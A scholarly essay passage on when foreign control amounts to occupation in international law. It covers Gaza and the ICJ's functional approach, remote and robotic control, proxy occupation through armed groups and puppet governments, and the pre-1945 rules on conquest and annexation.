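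Israel's Supreme Court accepted this position in January 2008 in *Ahmed v. Prime Minister*, usually called *Al-Bassiouni*. Residents and human rights organisations had asked the Court to stop the government from reducing the supply of fuel and electricity to Gaza in response to rocket fire. In the central passage, reproduced by the Israeli human rights organisation HaMoked, the Court held that Israel had not had effective control since September 2005, because its soldiers were not in Gaza permanently and did not manage what happened there. Israel therefore had no general duty to look after the residents' welfare or to keep public order. But the law of war still applied, and the Court's president, Beinisch, recorded Israel's commitment to supply the fuel and electricity that civilians needed for essential humanitarian purposes. The Court dismissed the petition on that basis.

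The Court held that Israel no longer occupied Gaza, but it derived this smaller duty from the armed conflict, Israel's control of the crossings, and Gaza's dependence on Israeli electricity, which had developed during years of military rule. *The Law Applicable to Non-Occupied Gaza*, a comment on the ruling, describes the duty as a "basic humanitarian needs" standard. It requires more than the law requires of a besieging army but less than it requires of an occupier. The standard has no obvious source in the treaties, so its content is left largely to the judges.

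A critique in the United Nations' *Human Rights Situation in Palestine and Other Occupied Arab Territories* calls the ruling's reading of effective control superficial because it relied on the absence of a permanent garrison and a military government. Israel's critics point instead to what it could still decide. A UN commission of inquiry collected the details in 2015, and the ICJ later quoted it. Israel watched Gaza constantly with drones and patrolled its waters. It enforced a no-go zone inside the border fence and regularly carried out operations there, such as levelling land. Gaza used Israeli currency, and Israel had to approve the drawings and quantities of material for large building projects.

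The population registry is the clearest example of how Israel could exercise control in Gaza without soldiers there. Egypt ran the crossing at Rafah, on Gaza's southern border, but only Palestinians with passports could use it, and only people on the registry could get a passport. Israel controlled the registry, so an official in Israel could decide whether someone in Gaza could leave through Egypt.

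Many international bodies concluded that Gaza was still occupied. Longobardo (2019), in *The Occupation of Maritime Territory under International Humanitarian Law*, cites the Security Council, the General Assembly, several UN inquiries and the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, and agrees with them. He also cites scholars who disagree.

Israel's case is strongest on whether its army could have resumed governing. Israel sent troops back into Gaza in January 2009 and again in the summer of 2014, and each time they fought for weeks and left with Hamas still governing. Some writers argue that Israel stayed in control because it could send troops back at short notice, but under Ferraro's rule about significant combat operations, being able to invade Gaza did not mean Israel could govern it. Israel's control of the registry and the crossings is better evidence of continuing authority,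 because Israel exercised it every day without fighting.

### The opinions of 2024 and 2025

In its July 2024 opinion, the ICJ said that a state cannot be an occupier "unless and until" it has placed foreign territory under its effective control. It may then be able to maintain that control without troops on the ground, provided it can enforce its authority, including by making its physical presence felt within a reasonable time. The decisive criterion for whether territory *remains* occupied is therefore whether the occupier's authority "has been established and can be exercised", not whether its military is constantly present. An occupier that withdraws may still owe duties to the extent that it can exercise, and does exercise, elements of its authority in place of the local government.

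The Court applied this to Gaza and found that Israel had kept key elements of authority, including control of the borders, restrictions on movement, collection of import and export taxes, and military control of the buffer zone. It concluded that the withdrawal had "not entirely released" Israel from its obligations, which remained "commensurate" with its degree of control.

This reasoning contains two ideas. The first is that an occupation continues after troops leave if they can readily return. The Court cited the *List* and *Naletilić* judgments for this, but both concerned armies that were still in the country and might be absent from a particular district. Applying them to an army that has withdrawn across a border extends them further. The second idea is functional occupation, under which a power that has kept some of its authority owes some of an occupier's duties. The finding on Gaza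 relies mainly on this second idea, since the Court listed powers that Israel was using and did not examine how quickly its army could have retaken Gaza City.

The opinion concerns a power that had first established its authority on the ground, since Israel had governed Gaza with soldiers for 38 years before it withdrew them. Nothing in the opinion supports the claim that a state can *become* an occupier from a distance, and the words "unless and until" count against that claim. The opinion is therefore easier to reconcile with *Sargsyan* than it first appears, at least if one reads *Sargsyan* in light of its footnote about establishing an occupation.

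Several judges criticized how the Court handled Gaza. *Separate opinion of Judge Iwasawa* (2024) describes the Court as adopting the "functional approach" there. *Separate opinion of Judge Cleveland* objects that the Court did not examine the long-standing situation in Gaza or identify Israel's obligations there. Cleveland also thought the Court had not substantiated its conclusion that Israel's presence was unlawful as far as Gaza was concerned. According to the journal JUSTICE, Judges Tomka, Abraham and Aurescu similarly argued that the majority lacked a sufficient legal basis for declaring the occupation unlawful across the whole territory, including Gaza. Judge Sebutinde would have declined to give the opinion at all. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, all but one of the fifteen judges wrote separately.

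Most of this criticism concerns whether Israel's presence was lawful, which is a separate question from whether it still had an occupier's duties. But Cleveland's complaint about obligations does address the weak point of the functional approach, which is that telling a government its duties are "commensurate" with its control doesn't specify what it must do.

The International Court of Justice's *Obligations of Israel in relation to the Presence and Activities* (2025), an opinion on aid to the Palestinians, specified some of Israel's obligations in Gaza. Israeli troops had by then returned to much of the territory, following the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. The Court found that Israel's effective control had increased significantly, and its obligations with it. As evidence, it cited Israel's military control of large parts of Gaza and its blocking of all humanitarian aid from 2 March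 to 18 May 2025. The Court held that continuing hostilities did not necessarily displace occupation law, although their intensity could affect what the occupier had to do in practice. Because the population was inadequately supplied, Israel had to agree to relief schemes and facilitate them. It also had to ensure essential supplies and not impede them.

Even so, the Court spoke of degrees of control and avoided saying that Gaza was now fully occupied. *Filling in the Blanks* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2025) notes that Judge Gómez Robledo criticised the Court for this. His criticism seems fair. Troops held much of the territory, so the Court could have applied the ordinary Article 42 test area by area and needed the functional approach only for the rest.

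### Which duties survive a withdrawal

In his February 2026 post for the Lieber Institute, Robert Kolb, a professor of international law in Geneva, distinguishes "Hague" from "Geneva" occupation. The whole law of occupation applies to Hague occupation. Under Geneva occupation, a duty arises "when, and only when" the foreign power controls the activity that the duty concerns. If Belmark left Tarn but kept control of the road by which food arrives, it would have to let food through, but it would not have to investigate burglaries there.

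The main objection to treating Gaza as fully occupied after Israel withdrew its troops in 2005 concerns the duty to maintain public order under Article 43 of the Hague Regulations. In Kolb's view, nobody can perform this duty remotely. Israel could have policed Gaza City only by invading it, so requiring it to do so would have given it a reason to send its army back, even though the law is meant to restrain occupiers. Functional occupation avoids this problem by dropping the duties that require people on the ground.

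In a post on Völkerrechtsblog, Oscar Pearce recommends taking each obligation separately and asking whether the facts bring it into play. In his example, a state withdraws from a territory but goes on requisitioning a hospital there. The Fourth Geneva Convention's restrictions on requisitioning hospitals should still bind that state, and one can apply them without first deciding how much of the rest of the territory it controls. This approach works best for prohibitions, because positive duties are harder to divide. A state that supplies half of a territory's electricity does not obviously have a duty to run half of its health service.

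The Fourth Geneva Convention gives this approach some support. Gül points to Article 6, under which certain obligations continue "to the extent that such Power exercises the functions of government" in the territory. The ICRC also endorsed a functional test for withdrawing forces in its 2016 commentary on the First Geneva Convention, before the ICJ took this approach.

Functional occupation makes the law less certain, as Kolb accepts. Gül repeats a complaint that occupiers choose which parts of the law to follow. He directs this at the boots-on-the-ground requirement, but it applies to functional occupation too. An occupier would have an incentive to hand over the expensive tasks of government one at a time while keeping the registry and the border, because each handover would reduce its obligations. The residents would still be better off than under a rule that ended all the occupier's obligations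 once the last soldier left.

Kolb goes further than the ICJ when he concludes that troops on the ground are no longer needed to trigger the law of occupation. His concept of "Geneva occupation" covers two situations, the invasion phase and the period after a withdrawal. In both, the foreign power has troops in the territory or once had them there, so neither involves a power that has never sent troops in.

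Pearce thinks the law should cover that power too. In the earlier post for ABILA, he imagines that Israel gives up all its remaining influence over Gaza in 2019 and restores the same controls, remotely, in 2021. The ICJ's wording would arguably no longer protect residents, because the new controls would not be left over from an earlier occupation. Pearce sees no good reason for this difference. He would apply occupation duties wherever a state can exercise, and does exercise, key elements of authority in place of the local government, whether or not it ever had full control.

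His example is clever but may be too close to the real Gaza to prove the general point. The controls would be easy to restore in 2021 largely because decades of Israeli rule had tied Gaza's economy and records to Israel, and a court could reasonably treat that dependence as a remnant of the old occupation. The requirement of earlier control is useful for a territory that the outside power never governed. Opinio Juris' *Symposium on Occupation Law* warns that too low a standard would impose positive obligations on states that merely hold a territory within their sphere of influence, while too high a standard lets them operate just short of it. Powerful states routinely influence their neighbours' budgets and borders, and calling that occupation would extend the term to a good deal of ordinary diplomacy.

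### Blockades, aircraft, machines and networks

Suppose that Belmark has never had soldiers in Tarn but can act on the province from outside. A blockade alone would not make Belmark the occupier. If its navy closes Tarn's port, people there may go hungry, but Aravia's officials still run the courts and schools, and nobody ashore takes orders from Belmark. Britain blockaded Germany throughout the First World War without becoming its occupier. In Gaza, Israel did more than stop ships and lorries, because it also taxed the goods it let through, which is an act of government.

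Belmark might claim to occupy at least the water. Longobardo argues that occupied territory can include coastal waters, and notes that the US Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual* uses "territory" for a state's land, waters and airspace. An older naval code, the Oxford Manual of 1913, recognised occupation of coastal waters only where land was also occupied. On either view, controlling the sea off Tarn would not make Belmark the occupier of the province's land.

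Permanent air supremacy gives Belmark more power, since it can watch and strike anywhere in Tarn. Gül cites the American air-power theorist John Warden, who concluded from the Gulf War of 1991 that air power could be enough to occupy a country. Later events in Iraq suggest otherwise, since Saddam Hussein's government went on ruling Basra while American and British aircraft patrolled the south of the country from 1992 until the invasion of 2003. Gül's other main example is Israel's dense aerial surveillance of the West Bank, but Israeli soldiers also patrol there on foot, so it is weak evidence of what aircraft can do alone.

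Drones that enforce orders are a harder case. Pearce imagines a state that has never invaded a region but announces a curfew there, enforces it with patrolling drones, and requisitions a hospital on the border. Taking over the hospital presumably puts some of the state's people inside, so its control is not purely remote. The curfew matters because issuing orders to civilians and enforcing them is one of the *Naletilić* guidelines. Pearce thinks the state probably lacks effective control. Under the 2024 opinion, it would not be an occupier, since it never established its authority on the ground. This result is uncomfortable for the people under curfew, but it is probably the law, and the drones perform only one of the many functions of a government.

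Suppose that Belmark garrisons Tarn with armed ground robots, which its officers command from across the border. No court has considered such a case. *Sargsyan* requires "foreign troops", and a strict reader could say that robots are not troops. But the American manual treats the type of force as immaterial, so an occupier can use fixed garrisons or mobile columns, whichever prove sufficient. This rule was presumably written for soldiers, but its reasoning concerns whether the force is enough to uphold the occupier's authority.

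The ICRC's 2025 Commentary on the Fourth Geneva Convention similarly extends the protection of medical convoys to remotely controlled and autonomous vehicles, and counts uncrewed medical aircraft as aircraft, according to Just Security's *Technology and the ICRC's GC IV 2025 Commentary*. The analogy is imperfect, because an ambulance does the same job with or without a driver, while a garrison has to deal with people. Robots that could guard buildings, search houses and detain those who disobeyed would nonetheless give Belmark the kind of power that Article 42 describes. If they could only shoot, Belmark would be in much the same position as with its aircraft.

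The objection about remote duties is also weaker here than it was in Gaza. Occupiers have usually left much of the daily work to local officials. Belmark could supervise Tarn's mayors and judges by video and use the robots to enforce its decisions. If the mayors and judges complied, Belmark would be governing Tarn through an enforcement presence on the ground, and a court would have little reason to excuse it from an occupier's duties because that presence consisted of robots.

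Control of electricity and communications is a different matter. Many states buy power from a neighbour that could cut them off, and nobody calls the neighbour an occupier. The UN inquiries that the ICJ quoted in 2024 mentioned water, electricity and the population registry, but the Court's list of the authority Israel had kept includes none of them. The list is not exhaustive, so the omission should not be given too much weight, but every item on it involves either deciding who and what may cross a boundary or holding ground by force. A power cut gives Belmark leverage over Tarn's government, but that government remains free to refuse Belmark's demands and go without power.

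Belmark might take over the grid and the telephone network by hacking them. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential study of how international law applies to cyber operations, concludes that such operations cannot by themselves establish or maintain an occupation. They can help an army that already has authority on the ground, for example by carrying its notices to the population.

The law of war might not apply to a purely digital seizure. Just Security reports the 2025 Commentary's view that a cyber operation with effects like those of a conventional attack would amount to an armed conflict between states. The Commentary leaves open whether an operation without physical damage or injury would also qualify, until states show how they will treat such operations. If Belmark took control of Tarn's networks without causing physical damage or injury, Aravia might therefore be unable to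 show that an armed conflict had begun, let alone an occupation.

The position changes if Belmark once occupied Tarn with troops and kept remote access to the province's land records after they left. The Convention forbids an occupier to destroy property unless military operations make it absolutely necessary, and the ICRC now counts data as property for this purpose. Michael Schmitt, who wrote the Just Security article and led the Tallinn project, finds that view reasonable but premature. If the ICRC is right, the prohibition would still bind Belmark under functional occupation. Belmark would not have to police Tarn, but it could not lawfully erase the land records.

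## Control through a local government or armed group

Suppose that Belmark arms a local militia instead of sending its army into Tarn. The militia drives out Aravia's officials and runs the province, and Belmark denies any involvement. If occupation required the presence of a state's own soldiers, any state that could find willing locals could hold foreign land without owing the residents an occupier's duties.

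Control through a local armed group is usually assessed as a possible proxy occupation. No treaty defines the term, but Just Security's *Russia’s “Occupation by Proxy” of Eastern Ukraine* sets out two tests. The group must have effective control of the territory, as in an ordinary occupation under Article 42 of the Hague Regulations, and a foreign state must control the group. There is no proxy occupation if the group obeys a foreign state but holds only a few hilltops, or if it governs the whole territory as a rebel movement that answers to no foreign state.

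### How much control over the group

The dispute is mostly about the second link, and it goes back to the ICTY's trial of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb accused of beating and killing Muslims in north-western Bosnia in 1992. Some of the charges applied only in an international war. The Yugoslav army officially left Bosnia on 19 May 1992, so the war remained international after that date only if Belgrade controlled the Bosnian Serb army it had left behind. The trial judges applied the ICJ's strict test from *Nicaragua* and acquitted him on those charges.

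On appeal, the ICTY (1999) rejected the *Nicaragua* test for organised groups. If a state hires one man to blow up a power station, a court needs proof of the instruction, because little else connects him to the state. An organised group has a chain of command, and its members normally follow its leaders. The appeal judges therefore required only "overall control" of the group. Providing money, weapons and training is not enough. The state must also help to organise, coordinate or plan the group's military activity, but it need not have ordered any particular operation.

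*Bringing Occupation into the 21st Century* (Gilder 2017) lists evidence that ICTY judges accepted of a foreign state's control over an armed group: the state paid the group's salaries, shared troops with it, gave it strategic orders or took decisions with it in joint meetings. The two forces might also have similar structures and the same territorial aims. The *Tadić* judges thought overall control might be easier to establish against a neighbouring state with ambitions to take the territory. That inference is a little risky, since a state can want territory without controlling the rebels who hold it.

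The ICJ has two stricter tests, both designed to decide when a state is responsible for a group's actions. One is effective control in the *Nicaragua* sense, which an order for the specific operation or an officer in command on the day might show. The other is complete dependence, under which the group has so little autonomy that a court can treat it as an organ of the state. In *Indirect Occupation and Direct Harm*, Niyo derives a similar "agency" approach from the Fourth Geneva Convention, which makes a party responsible for how its "agents" treat civilians. He would require evidence that the group works in the state's service, not merely that their interests coincide.

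The choice of test can change the result. The ICTY held that Belgrade had overall control of the Bosnian Serb army in 1992. In 2007 the ICJ considered the same army's massacre at Srebrenica in July 1995 and found that Serbia had not directed the killings and that the army was not completely dependent on it. The court noted that Belgrade and the Bosnian Serb leaders had disagreed about strategy, which suggested the leaders had some independence. Such disagreement would matter much less under the overall-control test.

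The ICJ rejected overall control as a test of state responsibility, but it accepted that the test might be suitable for deciding whether a war is international. It did not settle whether the test also applies to occupation, and ICTY trial chambers disagreed. In *Blaškić* (2000), one chamber held that Croatia had occupied part of Bosnia through its overall control of the Croatian Defence Council, a Bosnian Croat force. In *Naletilić*, another chamber held that occupation required "a further degree of control". According to Gilder, Ferraro thinks the second chamber confused control of a territory with control of the group that holds it. The treatise writers Eyal Benvenisti and Yoram Dinstein nonetheless prefer the stricter standard. The ICRC accepts overall control, as does Duss (2026) in *Book Symposium ‘Proxy Warfare’*.

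Overall control seems the better test, because effective control in the *Nicaragua* sense concerns individual operations, while occupation lasts for months or years. Under an effective control test, Tarn could be occupied on the day Belmark ordered a raid but not on the next. But overall control was designed to measure involvement in military planning, and Belmark's generals might plan all of the militia's offensives without having any say over Tarn's courts or schools. A finding of occupation should therefore also rest on some evidence about government, such as who appoints the militia's ministers and who pays its teachers. If the "further degree of control" in *Naletilić* is read as requiring such evidence, it is more sensible than its critics allow.

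Because the test for state responsibility is stricter, Belmark could occupy Tarn through the militia without being responsible for the militia's crimes as its own acts. Duss would close this gap with a special rule for armed conflict, making a state responsible for the acts of any organised group under its overall control.

### Donetsk and Luhansk before February 2022

Armed separatists seized public buildings in eastern Ukraine in April 2014 and proclaimed "people's republics" in Donetsk and Luhansk. Their control of territory is fairly easy to establish, because once the front line settled in early 2015, the "republics" ran the police, courts and schools on their side of it, and the Ukrainian government could not.

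Russia denied any involvement outside Crimea, and the "republics" described themselves as independent states. Ukraine called them Russia's agents and said the territory they held was temporarily occupied. But Sassòli points out in the Lieber Institute's *Application of IHL by and to Proxies* that Ukraine never accepted that the war was therefore international, and it did not apply the law of international war to the fighters it captured. It presumably did not want to treat its own citizens as prisoners of war when it could prosecute them.

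The evidence of Russian control varies over time. Just Security, drawing on reports by the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, reports that Moscow at first struggled to control separatist leaders caught up in murders and rivalries. Russian officers became deeply embedded in the command of the separatist forces, and by spring 2019 Moscow had also consolidated its hold over the political authorities. Russia probably controlled the fighting well before it controlled the government.

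Just Security also relies on the fact that the separatist leaders ordered a general mobilisation and evacuated civilians to Russia in February 2022. This is weaker evidence than the embedded officers, since an independent ally expecting a war might have done the same.

In November 2022 a Dutch court, the District Court of The Hague, put the date much earlier when it convicted three men over the shooting down of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 in July 2014. Relying partly on intercepted telephone calls, it found that Russia had exercised overall control of the Donetsk "republic" from mid-May 2014. In the intervening years, many lawyers had described the main conflict as a civil war with a separate Russian–Ukrainian conflict alongside it. Armed Groups and International Law's *Book Symposium Proxy Warfare and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) calls overall control "exceedingly difficult to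 establish" in practice. Donetsk is a good example, because people there needed to know their rights in 2014, eight years before the ruling.

The stricter tests would have made this even harder. Under the effective control test, lawyers would have had to show that Russia had directed each operation, and proof about one artillery strike would have been weak evidence of who ran Donetsk. Complete dependence seems implausible for the early years, when the leaders were feuding and Moscow could not always restrain them.

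Sassòli questions whether the "republics" could have obeyed occupation law even if they had wanted to. Under the Fourth Geneva Convention, the occupier's own military courts are supposed to try security offences, but Russia was not going to set up courts in a place where it denied having any role. He would let the proxy's courts try these offences, and he finds that similarly inventive readings make most of the rules workable. Still, he leaves open whether lawyers should give up an essential part of the *Tadić* approach because "unrealistic rules do not protect anyone". The worry is reasonable, but giving up that part would leave residents with the less protective law of civil wars whenever a foreign state hid its role well enough.

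### M23 and Rwanda in eastern Congo

M23, a Tutsi-led rebel movement, captured the Congolese cities of Goma in January 2025 and Bukavu in February. It appointed governors and collected taxes. Congo says Rwanda invaded and uses M23 as a proxy. Rwanda denies backing M23 and says it has taken defensive measures against the FDLR, a Hutu militia whose founders included perpetrators of the 1994 genocide. M23 says it is a Congolese movement fighting bad government and protecting Congolese Tutsi.

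In mid-2024 a UN group of experts estimated that 3,000 to 4,000 Rwandan soldiers were in eastern Congo and reported that Rwanda had de facto control and direction of M23's operations. In February 2025 the Security Council called on Rwanda to stop supporting M23 and to withdraw. Duss gives M23 as an example of proxy occupation in which the foreign state's regular army is also present.

If the experts were right, the military evidence goes beyond what *Tadić* requires. It is also stronger than the evidence in Congo's earlier case against Uganda. Uganda had trained and armed the main rebel group in the north, the Movement for the Liberation of the Congo, but the evidence did not prove that Uganda controlled it. The evidence that Rwanda controls M23's civil government is less complete, because directing M23's battles does not show that Rwanda chooses its governors or sets its taxes. In any town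 that Rwandan troops held themselves, the ordinary test for occupation would apply, without any need to prove that Rwanda controlled M23.

Niyo focuses more on who can actually carry out an occupier's duties. The foreign state usually makes decisions about borders and airports, so he thinks aid agencies should press that state to reopen a closed airport. The armed group runs the police and the prisons, so complaints about detention should also go to its commanders. The foreign state would remain legally responsible as the occupier throughout.

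### When a government's consent is its own

Control through a militia or breakaway republic is easier to analyse legally because the lawful government objects to it. The analysis is harder if Aravia's cabinet stays in office and keeps its seat at the United Nations but begins doing whatever Belmark tells it. *Puppet Sovereigns and Occupation by Proxy* (Vishchyk and Pizzi, November 2026) examines whether a foreign power can carry out a proxy occupation by controlling a local government that was previously legitimate.

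The standard definitions are difficult to apply when a foreign state controls the legitimate government. Just Security's definition of proxy occupation requires that the local body not be the legitimate government. Ferraro's test for ordinary occupation requires that the government has not consented to the foreign forces, and a cabinet that Belmark controls will say that it has. If a court accepts that statement without question, then the more completely Belmark controls the cabinet, the less likely the law of occupation is to apply, so the court has to examine whether the consent is genuine.

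Under the law of treaties, an agreement is void if one state obtained it by coercing the other's representative or by an unlawful threat of force. Kyo Arai (2018), in *Between Consented and Un-Contested Occupation*, applies these rules to consent to foreign troops. He adds that a government should give consent before the troops arrive, because it cannot freely refuse once a foreign army surrounds it. Article 47 of the Fourth Geneva Convention is based on a similar distrust of agreements between an occupier and local authorities.

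In Bohemia and Moravia, the Czech lands, Germany coerced the lawful government and then kept it in office. Emil Hácha, the president of Czechoslovakia, went to Berlin on the night of 14 March 1939. Hermann Göring threatened to bomb Prague, Hácha collapsed and needed injections, and before dawn he signed a declaration placing his people under German protection. German troops had begun crossing the border the evening before. Hácha remained president of the new "Protectorate" until 1945, with a Czech cabinet that worked under a German official who could veto its measures. The Germans arrested and later executed the prime minister, Alois Eliáš, after discovering his contacts with the resistance.

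Arai treats Hácha's signature as an indisputable example of invalid consent and concludes that the territory was occupied. The Nuremberg tribunal reached the same conclusion when it judged Konstantin von Neurath, the first German official to hold that veto. Norway was a simpler case, because its king and cabinet kept resisting from London while Vidkun Quisling ran a collaborationist government in Oslo.

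In Manchuria, Japan created the government that consented to the presence of its troops. Japan's Kwantung Army seized the region from China after September 1931, and the state of Manchukuo was established in March 1932 with Puyi, the last Chinese emperor, as its head. That September, Manchukuo signed a protocol allowing Japanese troops to stay. A League of Nations commission under Lord Lytton found that the new state had not come from "a genuine and spontaneous independence movement" and could not have arisen without Japanese troops and officials. Japanese officials held the key posts behind Manchukuo's ministers. Discounting Manchukuo's consent does not require proof that Japan threatened Puyi's government into signing, because that government owed its existence to the army it was inviting.

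The Soviet intervention in Afghanistan in 1979 had both real and manufactured consent. Hafizullah Amin's government had asked for Soviet troops, but days after the main force began arriving, Soviet soldiers killed Amin and Moscow installed Babrak Karmal, who approved of the troops' presence. Arai notes that after the killing, the Soviet claim to have been invited was no longer credible. Even a genuine invitation should therefore count as consent only while the government that gave it is free to withdraw it.

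Invalid consent removes one defence against a claim of occupation, but the foreign state's control must still be proved. The Nuremberg tribunal refused to accept Austria's supposed agreement to its annexation in 1938 as an excuse, yet lawyers continued to disagree about whether Austria had been under belligerent occupation until 1945.

### Influence, dependence and control

When a government falls under an outsider's power gradually, there may be no single coercive event to examine. It is then more useful to ask what happens when the government refuses an important demand from the outsider.

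A state with influence over another can punish it for refusing its demands. In 1958 the Soviet Union disliked Finland's new coalition, recalled its ambassador and held up trade, and the coalition fell within months. But the Soviet Union had had no base in Finland since 1956, Finnish voters and politicians continued to choose their governments, and in 1973 Finland signed a trade agreement with the European Economic Community.

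A dependent government might not survive refusing its patron's demands, but it still gives its own orders. Belarus since 2020 is probably the best current example. After mass protests against Alexander Lukashenko's disputed re-election, Moscow helped keep him in power. EUISS (2025), the European Union's security research institute, argues that a tacit Russian threat to intervene prevented defections from his regime, and that he had to accept tighter Russian control in return. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), his practice of playing Russia off against the West ended, and he let Russia use Belarusian territory to threaten Ukraine and other neighbours.

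The *per Concordiam* article "Is Belarus a Russia-Occupied Territory or Russian Ally?" records that two of Lukashenko's opponents have called for Belarus to be recognised as occupied, Pavel Latushka in March 2022 and Sviatlana Tsikhanouskaya in May 2023. Latushka's organisation, NAU, argues that Russia has imposed a "non-belligerent" occupation with the consent of a puppet government. The argument is strongest for the weeks around the invasion of Ukraine, when tens of thousands of Russian troops were in Belarus and Lukashenko could hardly have expelled them.

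The claim that Russia occupies Belarus through Lukashenko's government is weaker as a description of how Belarus is governed. Lukashenko had ruled for 26 years before the 2020 protests, with his own security services, and Russia did not create his government. He has kept the Belarusian army out of the fighting in Ukraine, and in 2025 he bargained directly with the United States over the release of political prisoners. *Belarus' Sovereignty in Question* (Molis and Pastorello, 2024) distinguishes sovereign states from satellites, and "satellite" may be the right political term for Belarus. A satellite becomes occupied only if the outside state can use its forces to govern in place of the local government. Evidence that Moscow appointed Lukashenko's ministers, or that his police took their orders from Russian officers, would change this conclusion.

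A local government under foreign control cannot block the controlling state's decisions. Hácha's cabinet could object to a German decision, but the Germans could overrule it and arrest the minister who objected.

### Unequal alliances

Many states host the troops of a much stronger ally on which they depend for money and defence. If a court could disregard their consent because the relationship was unequal, much of the world would count as occupied, and the term would lose its usefulness. Benvenisti's approach is open to this objection. Arai quotes him as extending occupation law to any administration of territory to which the population owes no allegiance, even on "friendly" territory. Arai replies that a whole population's allegiance is hard to establish, and that a lack of allegiance does not create an armed conflict.

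A narrower test is whether the weaker state can refuse the stronger one. If it can, their alliance is not an occupation, however unequal they are. The Philippines was far weaker than the United States, which had once ruled it and still had large bases there. But in September 1991 the Philippine Senate rejected a treaty extending the American lease on the naval base at Subic Bay, and the last American forces left in November 1992.

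Okinawa is a more uncomfortable case. Japan agreed in its peace treaty that the United States could exercise all powers of government over the islands, which it did from 1952 until 1972. A 1953 ordinance let American officials take land without the owner's agreement. For residents, this was very like the wartime occupation that had just ended, but without the protection of the Hague Regulations. Arai calls such situations "quasi-occupation" and argues for protections comparable to those of occupation law. That seems better than treating Japan's consent as worthless, although Japan gave it while under Allied occupation.

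The test also requires some connection to armed force. Suppose Belmark controls Aravia's president through blackmail, with no troops in the country, no militia and no threat to invade. The president gives orders to Aravia's police, who obey because they think they are serving Aravia. Belmark may in practice be governing Aravia. It may also be guilty of unlawful intervention, and any treaty it obtained by blackmailing the president would be void. But Article 42 refers to a "hostile army", and it is hard to find one here unless Aravia's police count as Belmark's surrogate forces. The *Tadić* test is hard to extend to them because it concerns groups fighting against a state and there is no fighting here.

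## Conquest as a source of title before 1945

Occupation leaves title to Tarn with Aravia, whether Belmark governs the province with its own army or through a militia. Under the older law, a sufficiently complete victory could give Belmark title as well as control, but victors tended to claim they had met that law's conditions before they actually had.

### The conditions for title

The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius argued in 1625 that an invader captures land only when it has enclosed the land with permanent fortifications, which the enemy would have to take before it could return. Vattel instead required a legal event, either a peace treaty or the complete submission and end of the state that owned the land.

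Lassa Oppenheim's *International Law. A Treatise* (1912) set out the rule in its mature form. Oppenheim used "conquest" only for taking possession of enemy territory by force during a war. Conquered land "remains legally under the sovereignty of the enemy" until the conqueror has firmly established its hold and then formally annexed the land. Oppenheim called the completed process "subjugation", but conceded that people usually called it "conquest".

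The first condition ruled out annexing a province during a war, even if the conqueror intended to keep it, because an enemy that was still fighting might win it back. Oppenheim wrote, "So long as war continues, conquest is not firmly established," and the Nuremberg tribunal later applied the same idea to Germany's wartime annexations.

The second condition mattered because complete control did not show what the victor meant to do. The victor might restore the defeated government, or make peace with it and keep only a border district. A formal annexation made the intention clear. Oppenheim thought that when the victor annexed the whole country, the same act ended both the enemy state and the war. He insisted that sovereignty passed directly from loser to winner, and rejected the view of some writers that conquered land first became ownerless and that the victor then appropriated it. If the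 land had become ownerless, a third state could presumably have claimed it before the victor did.

Oppenheim held that a conqueror's title did not depend on recognition by other states, and that a mere protest from one of them had no legal weight. He accepted, however, that other powers might intervene if an annexation upset the balance of power.

The date of annexation could matter a great deal to individuals. Count Platen-Hallermund, a minister of the Kingdom of Hanover, left the country with his king before Prussia annexed it in 1866. Prussia prosecuted him for high treason in 1868, and its supreme court decided that the annexation had made him a Prussian subject in his absence. Oppenheim disagreed, because Prussia had no power over the count on the day it annexed Hanover. Residents who stayed became subjects of the victor. Under international law, annexation did not affect their private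 property, but their new sovereign could confiscate it under its own law.

#### Land acquired by treaty

If the loser signed a treaty handing over the land, the victor acquired it by cession rather than by conquest. Prussia used both methods in 1866. It annexed Hanover without a treaty of cession from the king, who never gave up his claim, but it obtained Austria's rights in Schleswig and Holstein through the Peace of Prague.

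A state that acquires territory by cession takes its title from the previous owner, so its title can be no better than that owner's. Kohen and Hébié (2021), in *Territory, Acquisition*, cite an arbitrator's ruling that Spain could not transfer to the United States more rights over a Pacific island than it had. A conqueror that annexed a whole country did not need anyone's consent. Still, the loser's consent to a cession was often a formality. According to James Crawford (2019), in *Acquisition and transfer of territorial sovereignty*, treaties obtained by coercion were valid until 1928, so a government that signed away a province with an enemy army in its capital was bound by the treaty.

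A victor could also acquire part of a country without a treaty if the fighting stopped and the loser silently accepted the annexation. Oppenheim thought this would hardly ever happen in his time.

#### War between two states

The Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the ICJ, added a limit in the *Eastern Greenland* case of 1933. Norway had claimed part of Greenland's east coast in July 1931, and Denmark asked the Court to declare the claim invalid. Medieval Norse settlers had brought Greenland under the Norwegian crown, and Denmark kept the crown's rights there when it lost Norway in 1814. Norway argued that the crown had already lost Greenland when the settlements disappeared, and gave conquest as one ground for that loss.

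The Court rejected this argument. In the judgment, which WorldCourts reproduces, it held that conquest ends sovereignty only "when there is war between two States" and the defeat of one transfers its territory to the other. The rule did not apply where an aboriginal population had massacred the settlers in a distant country. The Court also doubted that the facts amounted to conquest, since Europeans still believed they might find the settlers' descendants alive. The kings therefore kept their claim through some two centuries without contact with Greenland, because no other state had claimed it and the people living there were not counted as competing claimants.

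### Annexing the Boer republics too early

Britain went to war in October 1899 with two Boer states in southern Africa, the South African Republic (usually called the Transvaal) and the Orange Free State. British troops took Bloemfontein, the Free State's capital, in March 1900. On 28 May the British commander, Lord Roberts, issued a proclamation, back-dated to 24 May, annexing the Free State as the Orange River Colony (de Bruin, Wessels and Henning, *Die Britse veroweringsaanspraak op die Oranje-Vrystaat, 1900*). Britain annexed the Transvaal on 1 September.

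The Boers were still fighting when Britain annexed their two republics. More than 4,000 of them surrendered in the Brandwater Basin, in the eastern Free State, but not until two months after Roberts had announced the Free State's annexation. President Steyn stayed in the field with what remained of his government and issued a proclamation denying the annexation. Wessels (2011), in *Boer Guerrilla and British Counter-Guerrilla Operations in South Africa*, dates the guerrilla phase of the war from March 1900 to May 1902, so both annexations took place near its beginning. As late as March 1902, Boer forces captured a British general, Lord Methuen, at Tweebosch.

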